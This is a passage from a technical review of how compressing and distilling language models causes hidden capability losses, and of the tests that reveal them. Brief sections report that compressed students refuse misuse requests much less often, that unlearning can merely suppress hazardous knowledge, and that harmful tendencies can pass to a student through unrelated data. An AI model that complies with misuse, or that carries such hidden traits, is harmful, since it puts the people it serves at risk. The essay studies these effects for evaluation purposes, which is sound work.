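| Qwen, Wanda | 90 | 93 | 79 | 84 | 94 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT | 93 | 94 | 76 | 69 | 90 |
| Qwen, AWQ | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen, GPTQ | 99 | 96 | 99 | 91 | 97 |
| Qwen, SmoothQuant | 100 | 92 | 97 | 96 | 99 |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 94 | 57 | 91 | 89 |

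Von Rad and colleagues use the term "knowledge bias" for a pattern in which scores on knowledge tests hold up while other abilities decline. Part of this pattern comes from the test format, because all six knowledge tests are multiple choice. A model that guessed every answer would still get about 47% of Llama's knowledge score, but almost nothing on maths problems with written answers. Correcting for guessing lowers Minitron-Depth's knowledge retention from 92% to about 85%, which is still far above its 47% retention for reasoning, so the format can't explain the whole gap.

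The category averages also cover large differences between tests. Minitron-Depth's 47% for reasoning averages 39% on GSM8K (school maths), 19% on the harder MATH-500 and 83% on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The 83% is little evidence of retained ability, because the student scored 27.8% and guessing gives 25%. Low-Rank Clone kept 74% of its teacher's score on GSM8K but only 21% on MATH-500. Among the knowledge tests, Wanda's 84% for Llama includes a fall on MMLU from 61.4% to 40.6%, while Minitron-Depth kept nearly all of its MMLU score.

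Von Rad and colleagues credit soft pruning for Low-Rank Clone's better results on languages and following instructions. But the teacher may also explain them, because it was Qwen, which lost much less than Llama under Wanda pruning. The larger Low-Rank Clone student kept 91% of the reference model's score for following instructions, while two smaller students kept only 60% and 41%. That test has 300 items, and the 95% interval for the 91% runs from 68% to 114%.

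### A safety average that hides a collapse

The intact Llama refused 87.0% of requests to help with misuse, while the two Minitron models distilled from it each refused about 36%. Their overall safety scores were still 86% and 84% of the intact model's, because those scores average misuse refusal with two other tests. One of these tests checks for exaggerated caution, and Minitron-Depth's score on it rose from 57.0% to 66.5%. Refusing fewer requests of every kind could raise a model's score on that test while also making the model less safe.

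The third test, resistance to attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, looks unreliable. Von Rad and colleagues report 19 scores for it, and 13 of them match some model's misuse score in the same table to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Their automatic judge also agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled answers in this test. It agreed on all 13 in the misuse test, so the fall in refusals is more credible than the average.

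One of their main conclusions is that retained performance and retained safety are practically uncorrelated (−0.04 across 17 compressed models), and they warn developers not to infer one from the other. The advice is sensible, but the safety scores behind the correlation include the doubtful column. The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not significant either, though 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

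### Which step of Minitron caused the losses

*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), the second Minitron paper, describes how NVIDIA made the two Llama students. NVIDIA had no access to Llama's original training data, so it first trained the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of its own data. It then pruned the model and distilled the teacher into the pruned version on 94 billion tokens. Finally, it aligned the students by training them to follow instructions and give preferred answers, with extra training on maths and code.

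NVIDIA released only the students' pre-alignment weights. Unless von Rad and colleagues aligned the students themselves, they compared unaligned students with an aligned Llama. The 76.8% they report for the intact Llama on GSM8K also suggests that it was aligned, because Sreenivas and colleagues measured 48.6% for the unaligned version.

| Test | Stage | Intact Llama 8B | Minitron-Depth | Minitron-Width |
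|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | Before alignment | 48.6% | 16.8% | 41.2% |
| GSM8K (maths) | After alignment | 83.8% | 71.1% | 79.8% |
| IFEval (instructions) | After alignment | 80.4% | 66.8% | 79.5% |
| HumanEval (code) | After alignment | 72.6% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

The students were distilled from the unaligned Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse misuse. Their apparent losses in these behaviours may therefore have little to do with compression. Once aligned, Minitron-Width followed instructions almost as well as the aligned Llama. The loss on code looks more like an effect of compression. After alignment, Minitron-Width had 95% of Llama's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, but only 65% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. An average of the two would not show that difference.

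*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) tested models on arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, with single-digit answers. The intact Llama got 58% right. Removing half its layers cut this to 13%, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing a digit. The released Minitron-Depth still had a large deficit after its distillation and some further training. Pruning apparently destroyed the skill, and almost 100 billion tokens of distillation did not restore it. Shrestha and colleagues treat the Minitron result as only suggestive, because its recipe differs in several ways from their controlled experiments.

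How NVIDIA chose which layers to remove may explain this. Sreenivas and colleagues cut the 16 consecutive layers whose removal least reduced accuracy on WinoGrande, the pronoun test. Accuracy on that test still fell from 77.3% to 59.5%, and guessing would score 50%. There is no obvious reason why the layers that matter for pronouns should also matter for arithmetic.

The failure to recover seems to come more from the training data than from a lack of capacity. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the released Minitron-Depth on general instructions with answers written by an intact model, and it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. The same student scored 71.1% after NVIDIA's alignment, which included maths and code, so it evidently had the capacity for school maths. However, the two evaluations may not be strictly comparable, and the alignment may have taught the student a new way to solve such problems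 instead of restoring the old one.

Shrestha and colleagues' own experiments had more mixed results. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models and trained each on answers from its intact version, a form of sequence-level distillation. Llama kept about 90% of its score on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63.4% on tasks that require written answers. They also trained pruned models directly on GSM8K's practice problems, which restored much of Llama's score but little of Mistral's. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model, while Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. These training runs were small, so they don't show that either model had reached the limit of its capacity.

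The choice of data can matter even without retraining. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama with SparseGPT, calibrating on reasoning problems instead of web text raised its GSM8K score from 36.9% to 55.0%.

### Less common languages

Languages with little available text are a reasonable test of rare knowledge. Von Rad and colleagues used MMLU questions in ten high-resource languages, including English, and five that they class as low-resource: Bengali, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba. They report no consistent additional loss in the low-resource languages. But their retention ratios do not correct for guessing, which makes retention look higher in languages where the intact model already scored close to the 25% expected by chance. The next table includes this correction, using averages recalculated from the individual languages.

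| Student | Languages | Intact | Student | Retained | Retained after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-Depth | High-resource | 60.3% | 46.6% | 77% | 61% |
| Minitron-Depth | Low-resource | 47.5% | 35.3% | 74% | 46% |
| Minitron-Width | High-resource | 60.3% | 46.1% | 77% | 60% |
| Minitron-Width | Low-resource | 47.5% | 35.4% | 74% | 46% |
| Low-Rank Clone | High-resource | 66.7% | 59.1% | 89% | 82% |
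| Low-Rank Clone | Low-resource | 48.2% | 42.2% | 88% | 74% |

After the correction, all three students lost more in the low-resource languages. The gap is probably too large to be chance for the Minitron models, but it could be chance for Low-Rank Clone. At the extremes, Minitron-Depth kept 91% of Llama's ability in English and almost none in Yoruba, where the score fell from 35.3% to 25.8%. The average over all 15 languages fell from 56.0% to 42.8%, which shows that the model got worse but not that it lost almost all its ability in one language.

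After the correction, pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT also lowered scores more in the low-resource languages than in the others, whereas Llama quantized with AWQ kept slightly more of its score in the low-resource languages. All the students were pruned in some way, so the scores can't show whether the loss came from pruning or from a transfer set with too little text in these languages.

### Distilled reasoning models

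Many recent students learn from long worked solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained six smaller models on about 800,000 answers from its reasoning model R1, roughly three quarters of them to reasoning problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% on MATH-500, not far below the teacher's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where the teacher scored 71.5%. After correcting for guessing, its score on these science questions was about a fifth of the teacher's.

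A student with 32 billion weights, trained on the same answers, scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. Since the transfer set didn't change, the student's capacity must account for much of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because each student was already a trained language model with its own knowledge, and the smallest had specialised in maths.

Training on R1's answers may also harm a student in other areas. Von Rad and colleagues measured a perplexity of 13.2 on Wikipedia text for the 8-billion-weight Llama student, compared with 5.6 for Llama 3.1 at the same size. The student may have lost knowledge, or its predictions may just now favor text that looks like a worked solution, and perplexity doesn't show which.

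### Abilities the teacher does not show

A teacher may have an ability it never displays. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge through further training, called unlearning, but this often only suppresses it, and a little more training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether such hidden abilities pass to a student.

In one experiment, researchers trained a teacher model that had never seen the unwanted material. One student, which already had the unwanted ability, learned to imitate this teacher until it behaved in much the same way, but it quickly relearned the ability when trained on the material again. A second student, which started from random weights and imitated the same teacher, learned the ability far more slowly. Ordinary behavioural tests before this further training would hardly have distinguished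 the two students.

They then distilled models that had undergone real unlearning, and found that students with random starting weights picked up the behaviour but not the hidden ability. To save computation, they also distilled an unlearned model into a copy of itself with noise added to the weights. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% of the computation. Most experiments used small models with simple language and arithmetic tasks, though the method also helped on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

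This kind of disappearance is the goal of unlearning, but it would be less welcome if the teacher had a useful ability that appears only after fine-tuning or with an unusual prompt. A student could lose that ability without any change in the benchmark score, since the teacher was already failing the relevant items. A student that starts from pruned weights, like Minitron, might keep a suppressed ability, and the same benchmark would miss that too.

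### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Preferences for other animals, and a tendency to give harmful answers, spread in similar ways.

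The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start from weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher then moves a small distance to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

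$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step can't move the student against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result, but it covers a single small step and doesn't apply to a pruned student, whose weights no longer match the teacher's starting point.

Transferring a trait is also different from transferring a capability. The student already knew what owls were and could name one as its favourite, so training only had to make that answer more likely. Learning which drugs interact requires far more information. Cloud and colleagues found one case that comes closer to a capability. A tiny network learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's responses to random noise, using outputs unrelated to digits. But the network shared the teacher's starting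 weights, and recognising digits is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. A developer who distills a language model on text without any pharmacology has no comparable evidence that the student will acquire the teacher's knowledge of drugs.

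## Tests designed to find a lost capability

A developer who doesn't trust the average score can keep the same questions but have the model write out the answers. In most multiple-choice tests, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others, so it can pass without being able to produce the answer itself.

### Recognising an answer and writing it

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, compared written and multiple-choice answers to the same questions. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and gave it 200 questions in each of nine languages, along with passages that contained the answers. Their main analysis covers the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats. After pruning, the model could still pick the answer from four options but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English,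 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. It rarely failed the same question in both formats. The multiple-choice score fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%, so it would have revealed little of this loss.

The pruned model came close to many of the answers it failed to write. When it could pick the right answer but not write it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. The model always wrote its top-ranked token (greedy decoding), so it missed answers that ranked even slightly lower. On half of the questions, the researchers also sampled ten answers from each model. Pruning cut greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a right answer among the ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt narrowed the gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili,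 and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic.

A model can therefore fail a question that it still has the capability to answer. A better prompt may bring that answer back, whereas knowledge that is gone has to come from retraining or from outside the model. A user who gets one greedy answer can't tell the two kinds of failure apart, and ten attempts help only someone who already knows which answer is right. Extra attempts also correct some failures in any model. They recovered 31.4% of the pruned model's failures and 19.5% of the intact model's.

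The study is less convincing as evidence that the answers survived. The right answers are phrases from the passage, while the wrong options came from other questions and presumably seldom appear in it. A model could often choose correctly by spotting which option occurs in the passage, without understanding the question. Wen and colleagues also tried wrong options that were spelled like the right one, but this doesn't remove the clue. Some of the failures may also be artifacts of the scoring. In their example, the intact model dates the discovery of the Azores to "around 1427" and the pruned one to "the 15th century", which they count as wrong although 1427 is in the 15th century.

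Mistral and Phi-3 models showed the same gap between formats, but the smaller Qwen3 models did not. Pruning hurt their performance on multiple-choice questions at least as much as on written answers. Because the passage supplied the answer, none of these tests measured how well a model remembers facts.

### Why pruning spares multiple choice

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found a larger gap when they removed whole blocks from a Mistral model with 7 billion weights.

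| Version | Multiple choice (mean of five tests) | Written answers (mean of five tests) | GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 69.3% | 22.3% | 48.4% |
| 8 attention blocks removed | 69.8% | 13.2% | 36.2% |
| 8 feed-forward blocks removed | 64.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

They explain the difference by following the damage through the model's last steps. Let $\Delta z$ be the change that pruning causes in each token's score, and let $p$ and $q$ be the intact and pruned models' probabilities. For small changes,

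$$D_{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) \approx \frac{\text{Var}_{p}(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The variance gives each token a weight equal to its probability. Raising every score by the same amount has no effect, but uneven changes among the leading tokens matter a great deal. If the top two tokens are half a point apart, they share their probability 62 to 38, and a one-point shift between them reverses the split.

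A multiple-choice test compares only the probabilities of the option letters. In pruning experiments, these letters usually ranked well below the most likely tokens, where pruning changed the probabilities less, and the most likely of the four letters often stayed the same. The test also requires only one decision. When a model writes a longer answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the text.

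He et al. largely blame the softmax function, which they say amplifies small differences in the scores. This can't explain failures under greedy decoding, because the softmax never changes which token has the highest score. They measured the change in scores by cosine similarity over the whole vocabulary, which barely changes when two tokens out of 150,000 swap scores. The other parts of their explanation hold up better. In the near misses in Wen et al.'s study, the first token was typically already wrong, so the wider competition seems to matter more there than the accumulation of errors.

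The test format can also change which components look unimportant. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the pruned models on MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and later layers also caused large drops in score. They attribute these drops to lost reasoning, though a model that no longer states its answer in the expected form would produce the same result. A developer who used the first method to choose which layers to remove could remove some that the model needs to generate answers.

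### Suites for particular abilities

Researchers can also test the abilities that compression seems likely to damage. An early example is LLM-KICK, a collection of existing tests that Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) assembled in *Compressing LLMs* because compression papers relied so heavily on perplexity. They pruned Vicuna models with Wanda, SparseGPT and magnitude pruning. Perplexity did not change markedly until 45–60% of the weights were gone. But on trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory, models pruned with each method had lost more than 5% of the intact model's performance by 30–35% sparsity, and accuracy collapsed beyond that. Performance declined more gently on MMLU, which they attributed to its multiple-choice format.

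The pruned models performed well even at 50% sparsity when the prompt included relevant documents. This suggests that they had lost stored facts but could still use information in the prompt, although Wen and colleagues' results show that this ability can also decline, at least outside English. Vicuna is an old model, but a newer study found a similar weakness in perplexity.

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama 3.1 8B in six ways and tested it on ten financial tasks. The table gives the average loss on five classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and on four question-answering tasks, most of which require calculations from financial reports. The intact model's perplexity was 7.22.

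| Method | Perplexity | Loss on classification (points) | Loss on numerical questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant (8 bits) | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ (4 bits) | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Simple rounding (4 bits) | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT (50% removed) | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda (50% removed) | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Someone choosing between GPTQ and AWQ by perplexity would pick GPTQ and lose three times as much on numerical questions. GPTQ is the only method out of order, though, and perplexity rose sharply for the two pruned models, which showed that pruning had done damage but not which capabilities it had affected.

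The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Pruning with SparseGPT lowered the model's score by 1.3 points on financial sentiment, but by 44.2 points, from 67.9 to 23.7, on a yes-or-no task about news headlines. About two thirds of the headline questions have the same answer. By the measure that Ye and colleagues used, a model that always gave this more common answer would score about 54, and one that always gave the rarer answer would score about 16. The score of 23.7 therefore looks more like a strong bias towards the rarer answer than lost knowledge of headlines.

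Unfinished answers, a similarly mundane cause, may explain part of the loss on numerical questions. The intact models reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on fewer than 4% of questions, but the worst pruned model reached it on about 45%, typically because it repeated itself and never gave an answer. Pruning evidently damaged the model's ability to finish, which a user would notice, but this doesn't show that it could no longer do the calculations.

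Pruning again with financial tasks as the calibration text undid some of the damage, recovering 8.6 of the 18.3 points that SparseGPT had lost on numerical questions and 8.1 of the 40.8 that Wanda had lost. On two of the numerical tasks, recalibrating GPTQ and SparseGPT fixed 53% of the errors that compression had introduced but only 16% of those that the intact model had also made. The new calibration text mostly seems to have preserved existing skills, although the questions that the intact model got right were probably also easier to fix.

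Targeted suites take more work than measuring perplexity because someone has to write or find the questions and mark free-form answers. Ye and colleagues had another language model mark the answers, and its verdicts matched a human's about 91% of the time. The suites also don't measure abilities that their builders left out. For example, a model used by a pharmacist could pass every financial test and still have lost its knowledge of drugs.

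### Which abilities a benchmark uses

Before writing a new suite, a developer may want to know whether an existing benchmark already covers the ability. Its name is a poor guide, according to Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*. They defined ten broad abilities, including deductive reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They used gradients to find the feed-forward weights that mattered most for those questions, set the top 1.024% to zero, and tested the damaged model on ten benchmarks. If its accuracy on a benchmark falls from $P$ to $P_a$, and guessing would give $P_{chance}$, the impact of the ability is

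$$\frac{P - P_a}{P - P_{chance}}$$

Llama 3.1 8B's score on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on the weights for time and everyday causes than on those for deduction. Its scores on the coding benchmarks depended on the weights for nearly every ability.

These profiles depend on whether the deleted weights hold the ability. Deleting the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems only from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04. Much of the skill probably lies in other weights, because school maths is unlikely to need so little quantitative reasoning. Kim and colleagues also found that removing some abilities raised LogiQA scores by one or two points, and they suggest that irrelevant knowledge can mislead a model. But LogiQA's test set has only 651 questions. If 10% of the answers flipped, the standard error would be 1.2 points, so these gains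 may be due to chance.

The method is even less suited to rare capabilities. If only 20 questions out of 10,000 need an ability, deleting it hardly changes the score, so the profile would show an impact near zero whether the benchmark contains 20 such questions or none. Searching the questions for drug names would be a faster way to check and would take less computation. Computing the gradients took eight graphics processors about 25 minutes. If that is the time for each ability, as the description suggests, ten abilities take more than 30 processor-hours before any benchmark has run. The experiment also removes the highest-ranked weights, so it can't show which abilities depend on the low-importance weights.

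### Comparing outputs without correct answers

Questions with known answers are expensive, but text is not. A developer can give both models the same text and compare their probabilities at every token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied two ways of measuring the difference. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other is the total variation,

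$$\text{TV}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_t(v) - q_t(v)|$$

which is the amount of probability that compression moves from some tokens to others at position $t$. Felicio compared both with the share of positions where the model's top token changed. (A changed token is not the same as a flipped item, because a different word may still lead to the same answer.)

Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of top tokens that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average of 0.03 therefore means that roughly 3% of the top tokens changed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot be read this way because, for a small shift in the scores, it grows with the square of the shift, whereas total variation grows with the shift itself. Suppose one text has a shift of 0.1 at every token, and another has a shift of 1 at one token in a hundred.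 The average squared shift is 0.01 in both, but the average shift is ten times larger in the first. The two texts can therefore have similar divergences but very different numbers of changed tokens.

Comparing published figures across models and texts is more error-prone with Kullback–Leibler divergence than with total variation. Among pairs of results from different models and texts, the model with more changed tokens had the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence in 10.8% of cases and the smaller total variation in 1.3%. Within a single model and text, both measures nearly always ranked the results correctly.

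Neither divergence nor the share of changed tokens shows whether the changes did any harm. At the same divergence on maths problems, and with nearly the same share of changed tokens, magnitude pruning lowered a Gemma model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8. Nikolić and colleagues found the same limitation in quantized models.

An average divergence can hide a rare loss, just as an average score can. Suppose a hospital runs the original and pruned models on a million tokens of medical text, and 50 of those tokens depend on knowing a drug interaction. If the total variation between the models averages 0.8 on those 50 tokens and 0.03 on the rest, the overall average is 0.03004, compared with 0.03000 if the 50 tokens were like the rest.

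The 50 values themselves are another matter. Felicio proves that the top token can change only if

$$\text{TV}_t \ge \frac{\delta_t}{2}$$

where $\delta_t$ is the gap in probability between the intact model's first and second choices. For another token to take the lead, the first token's loss and the other's gain must together cover the gap, and neither can be larger than the total variation. If the intact model was 90% sure of a token, its second choice had at most 10%. The gap was at least 0.8, so losing that token requires a total variation of at least 0.4, more than ten times the average in the example. A developer could list the positions where the intact model was confident and the compressed one chose something else, then read the text around them.

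Felicio's experiments concern averages, so it is still unclear how well such a list works in practice. The list would include harmless changes, such as a different but equally good word, and some places where the intact model was confidently wrong. It would also miss any ability that the text doesn't require. Because both models read the same preceding words at every position, the comparison doesn't show how errors build up when the compressed model writes by itself.

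### Slices nobody named

A list of broken items or changed tokens may contain a pattern that no one thought to test for. Slice discovery methods search for such patterns automatically. A typical method turns each item into a vector that represents its meaning, groups items with similar vectors, and looks for groups with unusually many failures.

Whether this works depends heavily on the size of the groups. In the benchmark with 10,000 items, 16 of the 20 drug-interaction items broke, along with about 5% of the rest. If the method groups those 20 items with 30 other questions about medicines, about 17 or 18 of the 50 will have broken instead of the usual two or three, which is easy to see. If it puts them in a group of 1,000 medical questions, about 64 will have broken instead of 49, and with many groups, a difference that size could easily be chance. The method also has to group items by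 the feature that makes the pruned model fail. If the model fails on double negatives but the vectors mostly represent subject matter, the failures will be scattered across all the groups.

A related approach is to report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. Unlike an average, this shows a collapse in one group even when the model does well on the others. But when there are many small groups, the lowest score will usually be low by chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting any item right and is tested on 1,000 groups of 20 items. There is a 91% chance that it will score 65% or less on at least one group. Developers should therefore compare each group's accuracy with the intact model's, and retest the groups with the largest drops on new items. Neither approach can detect a loss in an ability that no test item requires.

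### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model in public use may answer millions of questions, and some will be far more unusual than anything in a test of 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a way to estimate how badly the model will do on those questions in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They were concerned with misuse, such as requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals. A model may refuse every such request in a test and still comply with one that arrives later.

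A single answer shows only whether the model complied. Its probability of complying carries more information, because two requests that it refuses today may have probabilities of one in a billion and one in a thousand. Jones and colleagues measure this probability $p$ for each request in the test and convert it to a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises as $p$ does. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the upper tail of such scores follows a simple law. The logarithm of the share of requests that score above $s$ is approximately a straight line, $as + b$, with a negative slope $a$. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one request in $n$ exceeds is then

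$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose the line gives a probability of one in a million for the riskiest request in 100 and one in a thousand for the riskiest in 1,000. The logarithm of the probability halves with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The forecast is therefore about 3% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 18% for the riskiest in 100,000, even though no request in the test was nearly that risky.

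The misuse experiments used samples of up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The line behind each forecast depends on only ten points, so an unlucky sample can move it a lot.

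These experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, none of which were compressed. A developer could adapt the method by replacing "the model complies" with "the model gives a wrong answer" and comparing the forecasts for the intact and pruned models. This might work for damage that spreads gradually over many questions. A lost capability could violate the method's assumption, because failures would be nearly certain on one small group of questions and rare everywhere else. If the test happens to include no questions from that group, the line will be based only on undamaged questions, and extending it will not reveal the failures.

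### An order of testing for one pruned model

Suppose a hospital wants to replace an 8-billion-parameter model with a version that has had half its weights removed by the pruning method Wanda. The staff first list what they need the model to do. For drug interactions, a pharmacist writes 350 open-ended questions, worded as the staff would ask them, and the intact model gets 300 right. Forecasts made by randomly damaging the model could suggest which other capabilities to check early. This step can miss capabilities that nobody lists and those that the intact model shows only with a different prompt.

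The hospital then runs both models on ordinary benchmarks, keeps the item-by-item results and looks at each task separately. This takes little work because the questions already exist, and if common skills have collapsed, the hospital needs no further tests. But these benchmarks can easily miss a narrow loss.

Suppose that on the 350 drug questions, 24 answers go from right to wrong and 3 go from wrong to right. The exact one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.000025, below even the 0.00005 threshold for 1,000 slices. Testing one slice has far more power than testing an average, but it covers only the kinds of interaction that the pharmacist thought of. If no answers had flipped, the hospital could have concluded that the failure rate on questions the intact model gets right was below 1%, but not that it was zero.

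The staff now ask the 24 broken questions again as multiple choice, then with one worked example in the prompt, then ten times with some randomness. They do the same with the intact model's 50 errors, to see how many failures the extra help fixes even in a model that wasn't pruned or distilled. If the worked example brings back 18 of the 24 answers, a permanent change to the prompt may solve most of the problem. The other six may be lost, or may need help that nobody tried. An answer that the model gets right only as multiple choice may have been a guess.

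To look for unsuspected losses, a hospital could run the original and pruned models on a million tokens of its own records, then read the places where the original model made a confident prediction and the pruned model made a different one. Several of these places might involve converting doses for children, which the staff would then test with new questions. The comparison would not test abilities that the records don't call for, or detect errors that build up over a long answer.

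If the hospital prunes the model again with medical calibration text, it needs new drug questions, since it used the old ones to guide the repair. To claim that the new version is as good as the original, the hospital has to declare a tolerance and run an equivalence test. With 350 questions and the same flip rate of about 8%, the smallest tolerance it could expect to meet with 80% power is 4.3 points. A tolerance of 2 points would take about 1,650 questions. A model that passed that test could still get every question wrong on any type of interaction that makes up less than 2% of the questions, so the pharmacist should test the most dangerous interactions separately.
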